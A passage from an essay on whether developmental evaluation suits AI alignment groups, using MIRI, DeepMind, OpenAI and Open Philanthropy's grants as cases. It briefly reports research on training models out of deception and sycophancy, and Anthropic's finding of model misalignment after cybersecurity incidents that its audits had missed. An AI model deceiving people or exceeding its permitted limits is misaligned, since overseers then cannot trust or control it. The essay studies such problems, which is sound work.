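In 2018, Soares said that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research, not outreach. MIRI later reversed this. In its January 2024 strategy update, it said that it had adopted policy, communication and research as its three objectives in 2023, and that the first two would probably take priority. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

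MIRI gave two main reasons for changing its agenda. It had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also had more hope of persuading people. Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME* magazine in March 2023, and the response was better than MIRI expected. Senators later invited its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to a forum where the majority leader opened by asking everyone how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI says it would not have predicted that level of interest at the start of the year. It still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but considered it better than any other plan it knew of.

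*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reports that MIRI was expanding its communications staff and starting a team to study the technical side of AI regulation. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI explained in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that it should leave.

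MIRI's change of function interrupted work on the old agenda but did not end it, because the researchers planned to continue independently. One of them wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process, and later the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of their research time in the first half of the year. In its announcement, MIRI praised the team's work but did not detail what the team had and had not achieved.

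Other groups have changed their function by splitting. ARC also had a team that tested whether models had dangerous abilities, which became a separate organization, now called METR, in 2023. ARC kept its theoretical research, so the split doesn't imply that either kind of work had failed. Testers have to keep up with developers' release dates, while theorists can take as long as they need, and this alone might be a good reason to manage them separately.

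Ought, another nonprofit, began by studying how to delegate reasoning. It wanted to know whether people or machines could answer a hard question by dividing it into small pieces, with each worker seeing only one piece. If so, people could check a powerful system's reasoning step by step. Ought then built Elicit, a tool that uses language models to find and summarize research papers, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate company. A tool with users could be a good test of the original idea or a product that gradually replaced it. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know what Ought, before building Elicit, expected the tool to show about delegated reasoning.

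### Learning and drift

A group learns when it states an expectation, compares it with evidence, and bases its decision on the result. It drifts when it changes its agenda and supplies the reasons afterwards, or when shifts in staff, funding or fashion led to the change. A change can involve both learning and drift. A group can learn and still be wrong, for example by responding sensibly to a misleading experiment. It can also drift into important work by luck.

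The expectation has to come first because the same evidence can mean very different things depending on what people expected. Suppose a group thinks its method has a 40% chance of working. It expects that a method that works would produce a convincing demonstration within a year 80% of the time, and one that doesn't work 20% of the time. The year ends without a demonstration. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method works is now

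(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14

or 14%, and the group has a strong reason to stop. But if it had expected even a working method to produce a demonstration only 30% of the time, the chance would fall only from 40% to about 37%, and it should probably carry on. A group that never wrote down its expectation can choose either figure after the year is over, depending on whether it wants to stop.

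An outsider can try to establish when a group formed its expectation, got the evidence and made its decision, then ask whether the opposite result would have led to a different decision. If the group would have changed its agenda whatever the experiment showed, the experiment was not the reason for the change. Outsiders can often find the dates in the public record, but they can rarely tell from it whether the opposite result would have changed the decision.

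### How the cases compare

Google DeepMind's decision on SAEs is the clearest example of learning. The team had a definite expectation, found that it was wrong, and then reduced its work on the method. Smith and colleagues published the expectation together with the result, so readers partly have to trust them that the expectation came first. But the experiment's design supports their account, because it included unfamiliar prompts to test exactly the advantage they say they expected. A good result could plausibly have changed the decision, since they say it would have been a sign that SAEs deserved further work.

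The team's broader pivot is harder to classify. Its failures with SAEs and real changes in AI models both contributed. But the team also says it now thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is that the work seems impactful, which the team could only have discovered after making the change. The Sonnet 4.5 example also came after the team had turned away from SAEs. Nanda, the team's leader, had already stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given the day after the announcement, describes the team's thinking at the time. The announcement is therefore partly a justification of something the team was already doing. This makes it weaker evidence of how the team decided, though it doesn't make it insincere.

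MIRI's decision to start its new research in 2017 shows that a change can follow funding without being drift, because MIRI had said in advance what it might do with more money. MIRI (2017) noted that two years earlier it had discussed exploring several research programmes once it could support a larger team. Soares later confirmed that better finances had helped make the new directions possible. A change is more suspicious when a group sees merit in an agenda only after a funder offers to pay for it.

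MIRI seems to have ended that research in 2020 because of what it had learned. In 2018 it expected the work to last, in 2019 it was disappointed with the concrete results, and in 2020 it changed course. It also doesn't seem to have been short of money, since it had received more than $6 million in support that year and decided not to hold a fundraiser. But MIRI kept most of the research private, so the public record doesn't show whether progress was slow or its leaders had become impatient.

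A group racing a deadline should give up on a method when it expects the method to take longer than the time left. MIRI could have reached that point because the research was going badly, because it thought AGI would arrive sooner, or both. Soares mentions both speed and the deadline but does not say how much his estimate of either had changed. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) shows that the organization published forecasts of its progress in different research areas. Such forecasts are very useful for telling whether a group has learned, but only if outsiders can also see the results.

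Soares did not know why the project had failed. MIRI had learned that its own attempt was not working, which was enough reason to move its staff to something else. But anyone else who wanted to try the same approach would also need to know whether the idea was wrong or MIRI had executed it badly.

Part of MIRI's turn to policy and communication clearly came from what it learned about public opinion. It had thought that outreach was a poor use of its time, then it tried some, got a better response than it expected and did more. Public interest wouldn't help a mathematician choose which theorem to prove, but for a group that wants to persuade governments, it is evidence that persuasion might work. MIRI therefore had a reason beyond fashion to respond when AI risk was suddenly in the news in 2023.

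The evidence that research had become less worthwhile is thinner. MIRI's leaders cited their growing pessimism about the whole field, but no particular forecast that had failed. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She argued that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments might do more than a public campaign to convince regulators and AI companies. MIRI deserves credit for publishing her dissent, because it shows readers that informed people inside the organization drew a different conclusion from the same evidence.

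MIRI also announced a leadership change in October 2023, with Bourgon to take over as chief executive, and Stewart says that the handover coincided with the new strategy. MIRI might have appointed Bourgon because it had already chosen policy work, or his appointment might have contributed to that choice, but the published statements don't show which. A shortage of money is a less likely reason for the new strategy, because MIRI said at the end of 2024 that support from 2020 and 2021, along with its reduced research ambitions, had allowed it to go without a formal fundraiser since 2019. MIRI gave the same two reasons then as it had in January, that alignment research had gone too slowly and that only governments could prevent a catastrophe.

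At OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, staff and resources changed before the agenda did. OpenAI started the team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem in four years. It disbanded the team within about a year, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and, as Fortune (2024) reported, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In his account, no research result had shown that the agenda was failing. But Leike was explaining why he had left, and OpenAI's managers might describe the events differently.

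MIRI and Google DeepMind's team are easier to judge than most groups because they chose to explain why they changed agendas. Smith and colleagues published their results as informal notes because they did not think the results would make a good paper. A group that drifts can stop mentioning its old agenda and describe the new one in its next grant application. Outsiders may then see only a list of papers whose subject changes partway through. The public cases therefore probably make alignment groups look more thoughtful about changing agendas than they usually are.

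## Whether the approach suits alignment groups

Google DeepMind's team gave up on sparse autoencoders for good reasons, and nothing it has published suggests that a developmental evaluator helped. So the fact that alignment groups change their agendas does not show that they need one. The case for using developmental evaluation in alignment research rests on six premises:

1. The group's agenda is still in development.
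2. The group's surroundings change within the period of a grant.
3. Useful evidence arrives while the work is under way.
4. An evaluator adds something that research meetings and peer criticism do not.
5. The group can find and afford someone with both evaluation skill and enough technical knowledge.
6. The group's leaders will act on bad news.

Patton called the approach's niche "small and demanding", and anyone who proposes it for a new field should take that description seriously. An alignment group should have to show that the approach suits its work, and should use a simpler one if the evidence is unclear.

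### Patton's own lists

Patton and McKegg's list of suitable contexts includes volatile situations, problems with no known solution, several possible ways forward and outcomes that nobody can specify in advance. Alignment research matches all of these, but so does much of basic science. The list also includes situations that require people from different organizations or sectors to work together, which alignment research matches less well. A team can develop a probe on its own, although it will eventually need AI developers to use it.

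Patton's ten readiness conditions are harder to meet because they mostly concern the people involved. The right-hand column gives a rough guess at how well a typical alignment group would meet each one.

| Readiness condition | A typical alignment group |
| --- | --- |
| Commitment to innovation | Strong |
| Willingness to take real risks | Weaker if the next grant depends on steady publication |
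| Tolerance for ambiguity | Good about experiments, perhaps less so about interviews |
| Some grasp of systems and complexity | Uneven, especially about how developers would use the results |
| Interest in adapting to context over finding a standard best practice | Partial, since a scientific result should hold elsewhere |
| Commitment to learn and adapt | Easy to claim, so worth checking against past decisions |
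| Flexible designs, budgets and reports | Depends on the terms of the grant |
| Leaders who understand and support the approach | Few are likely to know it |
| A funder who understands it | Few are likely to know it |
| Readiness to stay the course | Difficult on a short grant |

A research group could meet all ten of Patton's conditions and still be a poor candidate for developmental evaluation. Many of the conditions concern whether a group is willing to change and whether its leaders will listen. They don't cover whether evidence will arrive in time, whether the evaluator will tell people anything new or whether the evaluator can follow the work. Patton could largely take these for granted with a leadership course, because its evaluators could interview graduates and report things the staff didn't know.

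### An agenda still in development

MIRI, ARC and Google DeepMind's team all replaced a method after they had staff, funding and published work, so an alignment agenda can stay in development for a long time. But even these groups spent most of their time working on an agenda rather than changing it. A team that has just chosen a method may need a year to build software and collect data before it has anything important to decide, and during that year it probably needs a good manager more than a developmental evaluator.

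One way to test whether the approach suits a group is to ask its researchers what result in the next six months would make them replace the problem, the method or the reason for the work. This is more useful than saying that research is always in development, which would apply to every laboratory and so wouldn't help anyone choose between them. The group with the probes, for example, could have named in advance the flaw that it later found. If researchers can only think of results that would make them adjust the probe, the agenda is settled for now and a formative evaluator would be enough.

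Developmental evaluation may suit some parts of a group's agenda better than others. A group can be confident in its method but not know whether any developer would use it. In that case, its evaluator should spend more time with developers than in the laboratory.

### Surroundings that change within a grant

FrontierMath Tier 4 gives one measure of how quickly AI changes. It is a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and the hardest can take a specialist several days. The technology news site QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best model solved about 5% of the problems when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, given as 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A two-year grant that started when the set came out would still have had ten months left.

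Earlier models had made some of this progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to more than half of the problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro did no worse on those Epoch had withheld.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the set. Astra's score is for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 version, in which Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. These changes explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 5% of the old set would have solved only about 8% of the other 31.

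But a mathematics benchmark is weak evidence of whether an alignment agenda is out of date. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3% of them. So a group that depends on people to do new mathematics did not become obsolete in September. Some alignment questions also don't depend on the latest models. For example, the question of how a system could reason about a world that contains it is much the same now as when MIRI took it up in 2013.

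Surroundings can also change too fast for the approach, as the USAID bureau's reorganization did. Developmental evaluation has most to offer when

time to get evidence < time between important changes < length of the grant

Developmental evaluation suits a group whose important changes come more often than its grants but less often than its evidence. If changes are rarer than that, the group can usually make a plan and keep to it, and if they are more frequent, the evaluator's findings will be out of date when they arrive. A group that studies whether models recognize tests is a good fit if it gets evidence in two weeks, faces an important new model every four months and has a two-year grant. A theoretical group might wait three years for evidence that its approach is sound, which would make it a worse fit.

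### Quick and slow feedback

Some alignment research now produces evidence within hours. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agent then used the score to choose what to try next.

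The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not do well by neglecting one of the tests.

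The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. Some of that difference presumably comes from feedback, but a comparison between people and AI agents cannot show how much.

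A developmental evaluator could easily report results like these within Patton's limit of a couple of weeks, but the results cover only a narrow question. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single test did not generalize. When they required the agents to find more novel methods for reducing sycophancy, the winning method did at least as well on the tests but worse in longer simulated conversations. They also warn that some failures have no tests yet, and that others may appear only when a model works alone for days, which would make feedback much slower.

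Anthropic found a more serious gap when it assessed its models' alignment after cybersecurity incidents. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. An evaluator who relayed the original audit scores every fortnight would have given timely but misleading feedback.

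In theoretical work, a counterexample can refute a conjecture in an afternoon, but it may take years to find out how much, if at all, a correct theorem matters for future systems. MIRI gave up its 2017 approach after about three years, and even then Soares did not know why it had failed. An evaluator in a theoretical group could record which attempts failed, how long the researchers had expected each to take and whether anyone else was using the results. That would help the group decide how to spend its time, but it wouldn't show that the theory was on the right track.

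Neither kind of work gets timely feedback on whether it helps make advanced AI safe. By the time anyone can observe that outcome, it will be too late for a group working in 2026 to have studied something else, so the last step from test results to safety has to rest on argument.

The evaluator can still get evidence about the earlier steps in a group's theory of change, and an agenda can fail at any of them. For example, Google DeepMind's team could see that its results with sparse autoencoders were discouraging without knowing how advanced AI would turn out.

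### What an evaluator adds to a research group

Patton compares developmental evaluation to a company's research and development unit, and says the evaluator helps turn a programme's development into that kind of work. This is a good argument for a charity that has never had a research unit. An alignment group's staff already test hypotheses as their job, so the argument is weak for them, and they may reasonably wonder what an evaluator would add to their weekly meeting.

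The study of automated researchers shows how much of an evaluator's work a research team can do for itself. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper about its method. The system then froze the paper so that nobody could adjust the reasoning to fit the result, which is much of what a decision log is for. Chen and colleagues also found a weakness in their own safeguards by noticing, without an evaluator, the sort of pattern one would hope an evaluator would catch. They rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but on tests of this size a fall had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear. All ten of the winning methods passed, yet in all ten cases the model became worse at following instructions. If the methods did no harm, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be about one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because the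 ten cases were not fully independent.

Researchers probably give less attention to why they are doing the work than to whether their results are right. A group can check every result carefully and never ask whether developers would act on a working probe, because none of its experiments depends on the answer. It may also keep careful records of its results but hardly any of its decisions. An evaluator could help by raising such questions and recording decisions.

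Outside critics could ask the same questions, but alignment is a fairly small field and the critics are also colleagues. The person best able to recognize a hopeless agenda may be a former member of the group, a future co-author or a reviewer of its next grant application. Such a person will readily point out an error in a proof, but may hesitate to tell friends that they should drop their agenda. An evaluator from within alignment research has the same personal ties. One from another field has less to lose by calling an agenda hopeless, but is also less likely to know that it is.

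An evaluator is more useful as a critic when a group keeps its results private, as MIRI did for most of its work from 2018. Most of the group's peers cannot criticize those results, and the evaluator may be the only reader who did not help produce them. But the evaluator also cannot check impressions with anyone outside the group.

A group should compare an embedded evaluator with cheaper alternatives, not with doing nothing. For example, the group could write half a page of expectations before each large experiment, keep its own decision log and pay an outsider to read the log twice a year. An evaluator might add very little to a group that kept this up, but many groups would probably stop at the first deadline.

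### Finding and paying the evaluator

An evaluator is a large expense for a very small team. Suppose a group has *n* researchers and can pay for one more person at the same salary. Another researcher would give it the work of *n* + 1 people. An evaluator who made everyone else's work more valuable by a fraction *g* would give it the equivalent of *n*(1 + *g*), which is at least as good only if

*g* ≥ 1/*n*

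An evaluator working with four researchers therefore has to make their work 25% more valuable, but one working with 40 only has to make it 2.5% more valuable. The time researchers spend talking to the evaluator raises both figures a little.

If an evaluator helps four researchers on a two-year grant drop a hopeless method six months sooner, the researchers save a quarter of their time, which would roughly pay for a full-time evaluator. But the evaluator would have to achieve a similar saving on every grant to cover the cost, and some groups will have chosen a good method to begin with.

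A part-time evaluator would need to achieve much less to be worthwhile. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, four hours a week would cost about $31,000 a year. But someone who comes in only on Thursdays would miss decisions the group makes on Monday. Four groups of five could instead share one evaluator, if they all trusted the same person with their unpublished ideas, and would then need an improvement of only 5%.

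Finding the right person may be harder than paying them. Few developmental evaluators are likely to know much about interpretability, and a researcher who knows the subject well enough might do more good by continuing to do research. According to Patton, several of the evaluators Cabaj interviewed thought the methodological problems could be too much for any one person, and suggested a lead evaluator who could call on a network of others. An alignment group could have an evaluator to ask the questions and keep the log, and a technical adviser for a few hours a month. This would be sensible for a group that publishes, but a group that is nervous about showing its results to one outsider is unlikely to welcome several.

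The evaluator must be able to follow an argument about a probe and notice when nobody has answered it, but doesn't need to be able to invent probes. A former alignment researcher who has learned evaluation would be ideal, and funders who want more such people may have to pay to train them.

### Whether leaders will act on bad news

An evaluator can do very little for leaders who don't want to hear bad news. Patton observes that visionaries often avoid criticism early on, when they are recruiting allies and need to keep up morale, and that this can turn into a refusal to face facts. He believes conviction and realism can go together, and cites Jim Collins's study of companies that went from good to great. Their leaders kept faith in a distant goal while paying close attention to unwelcome evidence.

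Collins named this combination after James Stockdale, an American naval officer who survived years in North Vietnamese prisons. Stockdale said that the prisoners who died were the optimists, who expected to be out by Christmas, then by Easter, then by the next Christmas. The story is a fair warning to a research group that has spent two years expecting a breakthrough in the next quarter. It is weaker as evidence about leadership, because Collins chose the companies for their success, and people tend to remember the leaders of successful companies as clear-sighted.

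Leaders of alignment groups have particular reasons to resist bad news. Some will have founded their group because they believed in a certain approach, and hired people who believed in it too. Evidence against the approach threatens people's jobs as well as their opinions. A leader can also argue, sometimes correctly, that a promising idea needs more time, even after a disappointing year.

MIRI and Google DeepMind's team show that leaders in this field can abandon work they have invested heavily in, though these two groups may not be typical. A prospective evaluator could ask a group's leaders what work they last stopped, what persuaded them and how long they took to stop it after the evidence came in. The evaluator should ask the staff the same questions separately. In a company, the evaluator also needs to know whether the team's leader can act on the findings, since more senior managers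 may control the staff and computing power.

### An excuse for not planning

Patton warns that staff can use developmental evaluation as an excuse not to plan, even when they know enough to write a theory of change. He advises evaluators to distinguish situations that people understand well enough to plan in the usual way from those so complex that people have to work out what to do as they go. This advice is sensible, but it may not stop people who dislike planning, since they can always say that their situation is complex.

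This excuse is more defensible for alignment researchers, because discoveries can't be scheduled. But a group that can't predict an experiment's result can still say which experiment comes next, how long it should take and what result would count against the method. The automated researchers wrote a plan for each of about 1,600 methods and still changed course when working on jailbreaks and on models that conceal their uncertainty, switching to a different kind of training once it performed better. An AI agent can write plans with very little effort, whereas a human group would not want to write one every half hour. For a human group, one plan for each large experiment seems reasonable.

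A group should be able to write down its next important decision, when it expects to make it and what evidence would change its mind before it hires a developmental evaluator. This should take no more than a page, which the group can replace next month if it learns something. If the group cannot write this down, the evaluator will probably either do the group's planning or make its lack of a plan look deliberate.

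### Which groups the approach suits

How well developmental evaluation fits depends more on how a group works than on its subject.

| Kind of group | Fit | Main reason | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit with ten or more researchers who test methods on current models | Good, if its leaders listen | Evidence arrives before decisions, and the cost is bearable | An embedded evaluator |
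| Alignment team in an AI company | Partial | Quick evidence and enough money, but secrecy, and managers elsewhere who can overrule the team | An evaluator on the company's staff, with access to those managers |
| University group | Partial | Doctoral students need topics that last as long as a thesis | A part-time evaluator, perhaps shared |
| Three or four theorists | Poor | Slow evidence and a high cost per person | Their own decision log and an outside critic |
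| Team that maintains an established test or tool | Poor | The agenda is settled | Formative evaluation |
| Group whose leaders would keep their approach whatever happened | None | Nobody will use the findings | Nothing, until the leaders change their minds |

An apparent good fit justifies only a trial, because nobody has shown, even for the nonprofit in the first row, that an evaluator would improve decisions more than a well-kept log would. The group and the evaluator could choose one real decision due in the coming months and, after it is made, ask what the evaluator contributed that nobody else had. A decision at least six months away would be better, because earning the group's trust may take most of a year, as it did for one YouthScape evaluator, and a short trial may then understate the evaluator's value.

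Developmental evaluation may suit a group better after it turns from research to policy. Its work then involves governments, companies and the public, who disagree about what to do, which makes it more like the social programmes for which Patton designed the approach. The group can learn within weeks whether officials reply to its letters or understand its proposals, though not whether a treaty will follow. An evaluator would also need much less technical knowledge to follow the work. By these standards, MIRI has been a better candidate since 2023 than when it mainly did mathematics.

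## What funders need to judge, and what developmental evaluation can tell them

A group that makes good use of a developmental evaluator still has to persuade a funder to pay for next year's work. The funder has several decisions to make, and evidence that helps with one may be useless for another.

### Five decisions

Suppose a foundation has paid for two years of work on probes. It can renew the grant at the same size, enlarge it or stop. If it can't afford everything it likes, it also has to choose between this group and others. It will then have to explain its decision to the people whose money it spends.

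| Decision | What the funder needs to know | What an embedded evaluator can supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | Whether the group would use another grant well | A dated record of how it used the last one |
| Enlarge | What extra staff would achieve | Where the work gets held up, and whether more people would help |
| Stop | Whether the agenda has failed, the group has failed, or both | The evidence against the agenda, and how the group responded to it |
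| Choose between groups | How much more each group would achieve with the money than without it | Little, unless the groups keep comparable records |
| Account to its own donors | What the money achieved, in terms an outsider can check | Examples, if the group agrees to share them |

Renewing a grant is probably the easiest of these decisions, because how a group behaved last year is decent evidence of how it will behave next year. Enlarging a grant is harder, because five people may do excellent work and have no good project for a sixth. Stopping a grant is the hardest decision to reverse, since the staff will find other jobs. A funder who stops because an agenda failed may break up a team that would have chosen a better agenda next.

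### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Coefficient Giving has published an unusually full record of how it made some of these decisions about MIRI when it was called Open Philanthropy. It changed its name in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead and published its reasons at length because it and other donors had found MIRI's work hard to assess.

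MIRI submitted five recent papers and results, all from its Agent Foundations agenda. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review them, and one of its programme officers, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection weighted towards work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new researcher would add. This was a sensible way to get evidence about enlarging the grant, since reviewing the best work of MIRI's most experienced people would have revealed less about its next hire.

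Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe, and they thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund.

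MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without time for much more discussion, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded to MIRI's papers.

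Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant because it doubted its own assessment, partly because so few people were qualified to make one. Paul Christiano, who had thought about the subject longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's early writing on how to give AI systems the right goals, and the researchers and organizations it had helped. Part of the grant was a reward for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would signal its attitude.

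It expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably want a stronger case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. The last condition is so broad that MIRI could have met it with work in almost any field.

Open Philanthropy didn't end up waiting two years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as its previous grant. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical about the value of MIRI's research, but more confident that the research had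 some chance of being extremely valuable.

Logical induction was one of the five results in 2016, but no outside academic reviewed it because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. A year later, it helped MIRI win a much larger grant. One review is weak support for such an increase, and Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant for that reason alone. Neither of its two main reasons for the grant concerned how well MIRI chose what to work on.

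Open Philanthropy used a committee of staff and trusted outsiders for its next grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read materials the groups submitted, discussed them and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Period | Main published reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Benefits beyond the research, and doubt about the funder's own low opinion of it |
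| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of one result, and less worry about seeming to endorse MIRI |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before, with the committee setting the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The same as in 2019 |

The 2019 figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and includes money added that November. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, which covers most of the last grant, repeats the previous year's explanation. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money together came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget.

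The published reasons became shorter as the grants grew, perhaps partly because the committee averaged its members' votes. If two members vote to give a group $4 million and a third votes to give nothing, the group gets about $2.7 million, a figure that no member proposed or can fully explain. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was not providing as much accountability, oversight and vetting as it would have liked, and hoped the committee would help. It discontinued the committee in February 2022.

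Open Philanthropy made the largest of these grants in February 2020. Ten months later, MIRI announced that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. That failure does not make the grant a mistake, since the money was for general support and MIRI was free to spend it on something better. But MIRI kept most of the research private, so outsiders had little information for judging it. A log of what MIRI had expected from the work, and by when, would have given the committee good evidence.

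### Competitions, counts and forecasts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funds AI safety research, held a competition instead. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes the institute's 2015 call for proposals from individuals, small teams and new research centres. The call began a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded. In a competition, the funder compares applicants directly before it pays any of them, though it compares plans rather than results.

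According to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute had awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, which had already published "scores of scientific papers". A count of papers shows that the work took place, but not that it helped anyone. It would be unfair to expect much more so soon after the grants, but a funder that still has only a count after ten years does not know whether the work it funded was useful.

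Smaller donors often rely on the judgment of larger ones. In an appeal to donors the winter after the 2016 grant, MIRI listed evaluations by Dewey and his colleague Nick Beckstead among its external endorsements. Dewey and Beckstead had investigated that grant, which Open Philanthropy made despite strong reservations. They may well have thought MIRI was a good place for a small donation anyway, but Open Philanthropy later warned that individual donors sometimes think its investigations are deeper than they are.

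Donors have similar trouble judging AI governance, which is work on policy and regulation rather than technical research. Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, found that 13 of 22 major donors who had chosen their careers partly to give money away could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies. The sample is small, and donors might find technical research easier or harder to judge.

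Funders can agree on a few targets with the group before the grant starts, ask it to put a probability on each, and score them once a year. In 2025 a climate advocacy group did this for its work on legislation. It gave itself a 60% chance of protecting tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power, for example, but only a 25% chance of protecting a federal loan programme's subsidy along with other energy funding. The probabilities show how ambitious a group is, since one that is 95% sure of meeting every target has probably chosen easy ones.

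A short list says little about a group's judgment, however. Suppose a group gives four independent targets a 60% chance each and meets only one or none of them. The probability of doing that badly, even if its forecasts were perfectly accurate, is

0.4⁴ + 4 × 0.6 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.18

or 18%, so the funder should not conclude much from one bad year.

An alignment group's targets may also become pointless when its agenda changes. The funder could let the group withdraw a target before the result is known, as long as the group records the date and the reason. The list of targets then becomes part of the decision log.

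Funders can also check their own forecasts. GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health, began to evaluate its past grants in 2025 and found that some had done much better than it predicted and some had done worse. A funder of alignment research would find this harder because it can't count lives saved. It could still record why it made each grant and review those reasons two years later.

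### Accountability for learning

Patton argues that the highest form of accountability for innovators is internal. He says they should keep asking whether they are living up to their values, facing reality and making progress towards their vision. He thinks funders should join in this questioning and accept serious inquiry, and the learning that comes from it, as a form of accountability. He admits this takes courage, because people may discover they have been deluding themselves.

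In his later work, Patton recommends a scheme from the Blandin Foundation in Minnesota, whose senior staff developed it during a developmental evaluation of the foundation's own strategy. It has three levels of accountability:

1. Basic accountability covers whether an organization manages its money and staff properly and does what it undertook to do. The evidence should come from ordinary management records.
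2. Accountability for impact and effectiveness covers what a programme achieved, which is the subject of traditional evaluation.
3. Accountability for learning, development and adaptation covers how an organization responds to what it finds out and to changes around it. This is where developmental evaluation belongs.

An alignment group would meet the first level if it spent its grant on research and kept its data secure. To meet the second, it would have to show that its probes worked and that developers used them. To meet the third, it would have to show that it noticed when the probes were failing and responded sensibly.

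The Blandin scheme supports a weaker claim than Patton's earlier argument does, because it adds accountability for learning to accountability for impact without allowing either to replace the other. A funder could accept all three levels and still insist on a separate study of impact.

The foundation was also examining its own strategy, which is different from answering to someone who can cut off its funding. *How Evaluation Affects Accountability Mechanisms* (Porter, 2020) describes these mechanisms in international development as forums where people exercise and constrain power. Tough self-questioning is valuable, but by that standard it doesn't make a group accountable to its funder unless the funder can see the answers and act on them.

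The Minnesota leadership programme, whose staff refused a summative evaluation, is a better precedent. Its foundation's board still had to make budget decisions, which Patton calls "summative-type decisions". The evaluators gave the board a record of how the programme had developed and with what results. The board sometimes approved major changes of direction and more money for them. It judged the staff's continuing development of new courses, rather than any particular course, to be working.

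So a funder can make decisions without a verdict on a fixed model. But in Patton's account the board kept paying, and sometimes paid more, so we can't tell whether the evaluators' records would have led it to stop if the programme had been going badly. The evaluators could also interview people who had taken the course, whereas an alignment group may have nobody comparable to ask.

### Learning without results

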